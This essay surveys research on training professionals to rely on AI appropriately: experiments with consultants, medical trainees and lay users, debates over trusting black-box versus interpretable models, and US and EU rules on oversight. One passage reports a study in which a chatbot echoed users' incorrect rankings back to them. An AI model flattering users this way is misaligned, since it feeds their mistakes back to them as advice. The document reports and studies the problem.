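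Simple before-and-after studies can make a course look better than it is. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) gave 326 doctors from 39 countries a 90-minute online course. The doctors took a test before and after the course, but could use GPT-4 only in the second test. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6% to 59%. Much of the improvement could have come from the chatbot, but we can't tell how much because no group got the chatbot without the course.

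### A randomised test of training

To measure what training adds, researchers have to give everyone the same AI and train only some people. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a rare experiment of this kind with professionals. In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. About half of them developed ideas for new products, which GPT-4 was good at. The rest did a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. According to MIT Sloan, this task was to write a memo to a chief executive about the company's three brands.

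| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Brand memo: share with the correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand memo: average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand memo: average minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

The overview slightly improved consultants' work on tasks that GPT-4 was good at. On the brand memo, consultants who had seen the overview finished sooner and wrote more coherently than those with GPT-4 alone, but their accuracy was 11 percentage points lower. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in ten, so the overview probably lowered accuracy, though this is far from certain.

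A plausible explanation is that the overview taught consultants how to get more from GPT-4 without teaching them when to stop relying on it. A manager reading the memos would have had trouble noticing the wrong answers because they were better written. The experiment used only one such task and a now very old model, so it can't show how often this happens with current systems, but it does show that training people to use AI skilfully is different from training them to doubt it.

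Warning people about AI's limits may not be enough either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the rest did, so they seem to have known that it had swayed them, but not whether it had made them more accurate. All the students attended the lecture, so the results don't rule out that more would have become less accurate without it.

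Studies of school students have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. However, it cites an earlier study in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

Such courses may usefully teach people how to avoid leading the chatbot. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that training people in AI literacy and in writing instructions for a chatbot made it less likely to repeat their incorrect rankings back to them. However, users' mistakes still got into the AI's advice.

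### Teaching people where a system fails

A lawyer who knows what kind of case a chatbot most often gets wrong can do much less checking. Suppose the chatbot makes 40 mistakes in 500 summaries, and 20 of them are among the 60 summaries about tax. As in the earlier example, each check takes three minutes, catches 80% of errors and saves 60 minutes per error caught. Checking all 500 summaries would take 1,500 minutes and save 1,920, a net gain of 420 minutes. Checking only the tax summaries would take 180 minutes and save 960, a net gain of 780.

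Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two figures to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern.

The chatbot made 20 of its 40 mistakes on tax, so the coverage for tax is 50%. It also got 40 tax summaries right, so the error ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. A lesson with low coverage prevents few mistakes, and one with a low error ratio puts people off many good answers. Stringham and colleagues use 0.5 as their minimum error ratio but accept that a much lower one could matter in medicine.

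With an error ratio of 0.5, the chatbot is still right two times out of three. Telling the firm's lawyers to ignore it on tax helps only if they would get more than two-thirds of those summaries right themselves. It is usually safer to tell them to check the chatbot's summaries.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that looks for groups of similar cases where people rely on an AI system too little or too much. The software used records of when people relied on the system and how well they did without it. A language model described each group, and new participants learned these descriptions before they started work.

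This onboarding made people 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in poor-quality road images, but it had no effect when they answered exam questions with help from a language model. Showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without any onboarding, made their answers to the exam questions worse.

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the exam experiment had measured the wrong thing, because someone who realises that the model is likely to fail may still not know the answer and so score no better. They used the same questions and descriptions, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 of 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail.

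But the participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and they saw the same questions before and after the lesson. No comparison group answered the questions twice without the lesson. The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures on some topics. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A lawyer could easily make the same mistake with a case that is only partly about tax.

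An organisation can show the relevant facts with each result instead of relying on people to remember them. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 lay participants, who judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI system was right in 80% of cases.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
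| Prediction, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. An overall accuracy figure helped little, presumably because it is the same for every case. Showing accuracy for similar people improved results by only 2.5 points over showing the prediction alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

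The extra information helped only when it was right. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's wrong predictions so that half came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw no figure, participants who saw one followed fewer of the wrong predictions with a low figure and more of those with a high figure. Similarly, a lawyer who has learned that a chatbot is good at contracts will probably catch fewer of its mistakes about contracts.

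### Does practice help?

The strongest evidence for practice comes from people who were also learning the job. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, ran an experiment at a Chinese teaching hospital with 336 medical trainees who were new to radiology. The trainees attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and then a 25-minute video workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. For half of them, the workshop also showed an AI system's output, which outlined the nodule, gave the probability that it was cancer, and listed seven measurements or other features. All the trainees then classified 30 new scans as cancer or not, and half of each group had the AI's help.

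| Workshop | Accuracy without AI on the new scans | Accuracy with AI on the new scans |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI output | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| With AI output | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI's output in the workshop used the AI better afterwards, scoring 81.3% instead of 75.5%. They also did better without it, so some of the benefit came from learning to read scans. The AI alone would have scored 83.3%, slightly more than the best group.

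The workshop with AI output made trainees more willing to accept the AI's correct answers but no better at catching its errors, so the whole gain in accuracy came from cases where the AI was right. In those cases, trainees disagreed with the AI 15.5% of the time after this workshop and 22.8% after the other one. When the AI was wrong, they disagreed about as often after either workshop (65.5% and 66.7%).

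He and colleagues argue that the trainees did learn to overrule the AI, because the result changes if the AI is counted as diagnosing cancer only when it gives a probability of at least 95%. By that standard, trainees from the workshop with AI output rejected 81% of wrong answers, compared with 71% for the others. This is not very convincing, because if the AI gives a real cancer a probability of 80%, the stricter standard counts that as a miss, and a trainee who follows the figure and diagnoses cancer appears to have overruled the AI.

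Trainees can also learn while they work. In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, one group used the AI for 15 scans and rejected 76% of its wrong answers and only 14% of its correct ones. On the next 15 scans, without the AI, this group scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never used it.

These trainees could see the scan beside the AI's answer, and a prize for the best performers gave them a reason to look closely. Someone who copies a chatbot's memo without reading the sources probably learns much less. It is also unclear how much an experienced radiologist would gain, since she already knows what a malignant nodule looks like.

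Practice with answers is not enough if it doesn't show people which results to doubt. All participants in the income experiment had ten practice cases and learned the right answer after every case, but those who saw only the AI's predictions scored 79%, slightly less than if they had always followed the AI. A good set of practice cases would therefore focus on the system's typical errors.

Trainees who review ten random cases from a fairly good system will often see no errors, which could give them too much confidence in it. But if a trainer chooses ten cases that include five failures, trainees may conclude that the system is wrong half the time, so the trainer should also tell them the real error rate.

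### How long does the benefit last?

Nobody has shown that the benefits of this training last for months. He et al. tested trainees straight after the workshop, and Stringham et al. tested people within a single session of up to 75 minutes. The best evidence comes from the eight-week Google study, in which only about half of the pathologists mentioned the main rule at the end, despite weekly reminders. One said that rereading the material after a couple of weeks would have been a good idea. Software could instead show the rule whenever it applies, for example each time the AI assigns grade group 1.

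Putting 25 doctors through a 20-hour course takes 500 hours of their time, while a 25-minute workshop for the same group takes about ten. Many professionals won't finish even a short course. In the study by Qunaibi and colleagues, fewer than one in five eligible doctors completed the 90-minute course and both tests. A short lesson about one system takes little of the attendees' time, but someone first has to find the system's weaknesses. For the Google team, this meant paying experts to label images again.

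Teaching professionals where a model fails may have to start again when the supplier replaces the model. Stringham and colleagues compared several language models on the same set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 had five kinds of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11% of its errors. Its remaining errors were spread over many kinds of problem, which makes it harder to teach professionals when to expect them.

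Lawyers who remember a lesson about an earlier model may check the wrong summaries. Knowledge of their own job and the habit of checking probably stay useful longer than lessons about a particular model, though none of these studies tested this. A firm can rerun its stored test cases on a new version, count the errors by type of case, and send its lawyers a revised list of what to check.

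## Is it reasonable to rely on an AI system that others have tested but nobody can explain?

Relying on such a system is often reasonable if it was tested on cases like the one at hand. If independent testers have shown that it does better than professionals on those cases, a professional has good reason to take its answers seriously, even if nobody can explain them. But the tests show only how often the system was right in the past, not whether its answer in a new case is right or what the professional should do about it.

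Philosophers have mostly discussed this question with doctors in mind. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) distinguishes two positions. On the Validation View, a doctor may use a black box's output if the system has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output.

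### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have given lithium to patients with unstable moods for decades, and nobody is sure why it helps. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these drugs to argue that doctors should not reject an accurate AI system for being opaque. He thinks patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows how, and he called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument before criticising it.

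The comparison depends on three premises: that trials alone can justify using a drug, that testers can check an AI system as well as they check a drug, and that a system will benefit patients if it passes.

The first premise is mostly sound, because a convincing explanation is a poor substitute for a trial. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, reasoning that taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. When researchers later compared this operation with smaller ones, they found that patients who had the smaller operations lived just as long.

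The second premise is weaker, because aspirin stays the same while software and its surroundings change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are unclear, the system rightly treats their postcode as a sign that the cancer is serious. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system still judges cancers the same way, so some patients have surgery they don't need. Nobody notices the error, because removing a harmless tumour looks like successful treatment.

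Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial could expose this. Pathologists might become suspicious sooner if they kept finding mild tumours in patients the system had rated as serious cases, but someone would have to compare their findings with the ratings. Freezing the software would not have helped, because the neighbourhood changed. Drugs have a similar problem when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, so the difference between drugs and AI systems is one of degree. It is still a large difference, because AI software can change every few months, unlike a drug such as aspirin.

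Doctors also tend to know more about which patients a drug suits than about which patients an AI system suits. Before prescribing lithium, for example, a doctor can look up who took part in the trials. In an interview reported in *The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024), a French oncologist said doctors would likewise need to know which patients an AI system had learned from. Otherwise they might use it on people it was never meant for.

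The third premise is the weakest. Unlike good drug trials, most tests of AI measure how often its answers are correct rather than what happens to patients. Most AI devices on the American market were cleared for sale because their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, which often requires no trial in patients. Hatherley and colleagues point out that an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore or misread it, and that experts are especially likely to reject a system they find opaque. They conclude that a less accurate system that doctors can understand may sometimes be better for patients.

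They don't give a measured example, but a less accurate system could lead to more correct decisions if doctors accepted its answers more often. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases without help. A black box is right in 90%, but they accept its answer only half the time, more or less at random, so they end up right in 85%. A system they can understand is right in only 88%, but they accept its answer nine times out of ten and end up right in about 87%. If the hospital could persuade them to follow the black box every time, they would reach 90%. The example also assumes that doctors more often follow systems they understand, and the experiments on explanations gave little sign that understanding a system makes them better at choosing when to follow it.

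The people who test an AI system may want it to do well. Drug companies also pay for many of the trials of their own products, but a regulator normally sees the results before anyone can sell the drug. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders discovered how many cases it missed.

### Does a good track record justify believing a result?

Even if the comparison with drugs is imperfect, a professional might be justified in believing a system simply because it is usually right. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this view, which they call "computational reliabilism", in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing that its next dose is right, even though none of them can follow the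 calculation.

Staff need grounds for thinking the system reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four:

- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results don't depend on some quirk of the model.
- Similar systems have a history of success or failure.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can do the same job. If a second program produces a coloured map to explain the first, the doctor has to trust the second program, and she can't see how that one works either. This is a good objection when a professional has to take the explanation on faith, but a weaker one when she can check it against something else, such as the scan itself or a clause in a contract.

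The harder problem for their view is that a track record is an average. In the earlier yes-or-no example, suppose the system is right in 90% of cases, the doctor is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. When they disagree, the system is therefore right 18 times out of 26, or about 69% of the time. The doctor should usually defer to the system in these cases, but she should be much less confident in it than if it were right 90% of the time.

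Now suppose that this patient's signs are unusually clear, and that in such cases she is right 98% of the time. If the system is no better than usual with these patients, it is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of cases, while she is right and it is wrong in 0.98 × 0.1 = 9.8%. When they disagree, she is right about 84% of the time and should keep her own answer. The system's average accuracy is still useful in a single case, but she has to combine it with what she knows about the patient. To do this well, she needs a realistic idea of her own accuracy, which many professionals have never had the chance to measure.

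A system's average accuracy may also have been measured somewhere unlike the place where it will be used. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed in reliability between the New York cancer centre that helped to develop it and a hospital in Copenhagen. An oncologist told Desmoulin about inviting an IBM scientist to meet doctors in France and giving him four or five example cases. Of the five, the oncologist recalled, "three were mistakes". Doctors can't estimate an error rate from five hand-picked cases, but those mistakes were a good reason to ask for a proper local test.

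Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system identifies a premature baby as likely to develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors can agree completely about the risk and still disagree about the treatment. Both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

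Durán and Jongsma also think that doctors can be responsible for what they do with opaque results, as they already are with MRI scanners, which few of them could fully explain. The comparison works better for some AI tools than for others. A radiologist interprets an MRI image herself, and if an AI tool circles part of a lung scan, she can at least examine that area, but a risk score alone gives her nothing to interpret.

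### Models that people can read

Some black boxes may be unnecessary. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models, which are simple or constrained enough for people to see how they reach a result. She says that an explanation added to a black box afterwards must be wrong some of the time, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it.

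Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. She reports that three simple rules, based only on age and past crimes, predict new arrests equally well. A lawyer could read these rules in a minute and point out if the court had counted a conviction twice.

With COMPAS, such errors are easy to make and hard to find. If each of the 130 answers has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance that a questionnaire contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. By contrast, anyone reading the three rules would see that they leave out the current crime.

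Rudin argues that a simpler model need not be less accurate, as many people assume, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the mistakes they noticed in the data. She thinks companies prefer black boxes partly because it is hard to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

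A study of pneumonia patients supports her. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But the models had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, which was true in the records because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could safely go home, it might have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. More tests on the same kind of records would not have revealed the danger, since the prediction was accurate, but a doctor reading an interpretable model would probably have spotted it immediately.

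Defenders of testing can correctly reply that the hospital would have been using the model for a decision nobody had tested. But a trial that sent asthmatic patients home to see what happened would have put them in danger. Examining how a model makes its predictions can catch some dangerous mistakes with little effort before a trial begins.

Rudin's argument applies to only some of the AI systems professionals now use. Three rules can replace a risk score, but they can't summarise a contract or find a nodule on a scan. She says developers can make systems that read images somewhat more interpretable without making them less accurate, though she admits that interpretability is much harder even to define for these systems. Her advice is most useful to a court or bank about to buy a black-box risk score, which should first ask whether anyone has tried a simple model on the same data.

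### What doctors lose when they can't see the reasons

A doctor who sees only an AI system's recommendation, and not the reasons for it, may miss a chance to learn. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment while an AI system recommends another. She sees that the system gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind, and she will remember the risk when she sees the next patient. If she had followed a black box's recommendation, this patient would have done just as well, but she would not have learned about the risk.

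Lim and colleagues use the term "critical engagement" for when a doctor finds out why a system made its recommendation, weighs those reasons against her own, and then decides whether to change her mind. They mention a study of cardiac arrest patients in which a model's explanation drew attention to creatinine, a substance in the blood used to measure kidney function. The researchers then included it in a new score for deciding who should get a certain treatment.

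If a black box disagrees with the same doctor and is more accurate than she is, keeping to her own view will probably be worse for the patient. But if she defers to the system, she acts against her own judgement without knowing where it went wrong. Lim and colleagues think this damages her integrity, which seems a little strong, because doctors regularly defer to laboratory results and specialists' opinions without being able to reproduce the reasoning behind them. It is more serious that she can't learn from the disagreement, especially if she is a trainee who will one day have to notice when the system is wrong.

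Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency is one reason to prefer a system, and that greater accuracy may outweigh it. They accept that transparency may be worth less in an emergency, when a doctor has no time to study the system's reasons. They also hope that transparency will reduce over-reliance, but part of their evidence is the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose participants were not doctors.

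Their argument also works only if the explanation is faithful, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes explanations added afterwards as unstable, only partly faithful and insufficiently tested in clinics. Holm discusses a well-known critique by Ghassemi and co-authors, who think explanations can help developers but can't justify relying on an individual result. If a coloured map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still doesn't know what about that area mattered. She is likely to assume the system noticed what she would have noticed, which gives her more confidence without good reason. Ghassemi and co-authors want hospitals to rely instead on "thorough and rigorous validation" in many different populations.

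Holm replies that a simplified explanation can still be a real one. Physicists explain how gases behave with a law that treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, although real molecules take up space and do attract each other. But physicists have tested the gas law for centuries and know roughly when it fails, while nobody knows when most of the coloured maps used to explain AI outputs fail.

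An example from Lim and colleagues shows how easily people guess at the reasons an AI system's explanation leaves out. A system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal and, according to the explanation, gives a lot of weight to his playing badminton. Lim and colleagues suggest that badminton might stand for an active way of life, and that his doctor could use this to start a conversation about what matters to him. That conversation might be useful, but the doctor would be guessing why the system gave badminton so much weight, which is the mistake that Ghassemi and co-authors warn about.

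Lim and colleagues don't think a language model would solve the problem, even though it could supply a more sensible reason for Hal's treatment. They compare such a model to a skilled speaker whom a doctor hires to justify all her decisions. The speaker could defend a bad decision as fluently as a good one, so patients couldn't tell from a good defence whether the decision was good.

Patients may need to know the reasons for an AI system's recommendation even when their doctor doesn't. In an example Holm takes from other philosophers, an AI system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Holm thinks the system's accuracy is not enough to justify following it in this case, because the patient and her doctor are supposed to decide together. To do that, they need to know why the system predicts that this operation will work better than the other treatments.

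The patient needs some information that has little to do with how the system works, such as her chances of survival with each treatment, the side effects, and how certain these figures are. Good tests can supply much of this. She also needs to know how the system defines a good result because, as Véliz and colleagues point out, a recommendation can contain hidden judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the system list several suitable treatments with their risks, so that patients can apply their own values. This would help even if the system remained a black box.

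The professionals in Desmoulin's study worried about opacity, but they cared much more about the training data and how developers had validated a system than about its internal logic. She drew on 15 interviews with people working on AI for cancer and seven evaluation forms from neurologists who had tried a prototype for multiple sclerosis. One radiologist preferred a mammography tool whose figures had a plain meaning. If it circled a spot and showed 63%, then 63% of similar images in its database had been cancer. All the participants were involved in developing medical AI, so other doctors may feel differently. But the review *To explain or not to explain?* also cites researchers who argue that health professionals would rather have a trustworthy source they can use than a complete account of how it works.

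### What the law requires

American law partly treats testing and review by a doctor as alternatives. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency advises developers to describe in plain language what data the software uses, how it arrives at a recommendation and how they validated it.

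Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner, lists the patient's relevant test results and quotes the treatment guideline. A doctor can check all of this, so the program may be exempt from the FDA's rules for medical devices. If the program shows only a score, the FDA will probably treat it as a device, in which case the developer has to meet the agency's requirements for safety and effectiveness. Software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so a tool that circles areas on lung scans would count as a device however well it explained its choices.

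This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor with three minutes per patient may never do so, and an exempt program could then reach patients without review by a regulator or a doctor.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many professions and divides duties between developers and "deployers", the organisations that use their systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that contain AI and many systems for recruitment, credit and the courts.

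Developers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, but this doesn't require anyone to explain every step inside a neural network. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or overrule the output.

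As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the original Act, they were to start in August 2027 for medical devices and in August 2026 for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest for medical devices and December 2027 for the other high-risk systems.

The Act's rule on AI literacy took effect much earlier, in February 2025, and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It required developers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough for the setting in which they used it. The Commission's 2025 proposal would replace this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. The original rule set no test or number of training hours, so an employer could easily respond with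 a general course, which might leave staff no better at recognising where their own system fails.

France went further than the EU on explanations. Under a 2021 law that Desmoulin discusses, health professionals must tell patients when they use systems trained on large amounts of data, and designers must make sure users can understand how these systems work. Lawyers still disagree about how much designers have to explain and what should happen if nobody can explain a system's logic.

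### What outside testers can vouch for

An outside tester can report how one version of a system scored on particular cases, judged against a particular ground truth. A professional who wants to rely on that score has to decide how closely her own work resembles the test. If a tester found that a chatbot summarised 95% of commercial contracts correctly, that result is much more useful to a lawyer who handles commercial contracts than to one who mostly handles tax disputes.

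She should also find out who chose the cases, who paid for the test, and whether the developer could have stopped the tester from publishing a bad result. A test by people with no stake in the product is better evidence, but independence can't make up for unsuitable cases. A regulator's approval covers only a stated use. A hospital that buys a tool approved for sorting urgent X-rays can't assume the tool is good enough to rule out disease.

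Outside groups also test the newest general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These tests matter a great deal to public safety, but a lawyer can learn almost nothing from them about whether a model is good at legal research. A model could be harmless because it is bad at chemistry and also be bad at law, while one so capable that its developer has to restrict it could still occasionally invent a precedent. If a supplier tells her that independent experts tested its model before release, she should ask what they tested it for and how often the model missed a relevant case.
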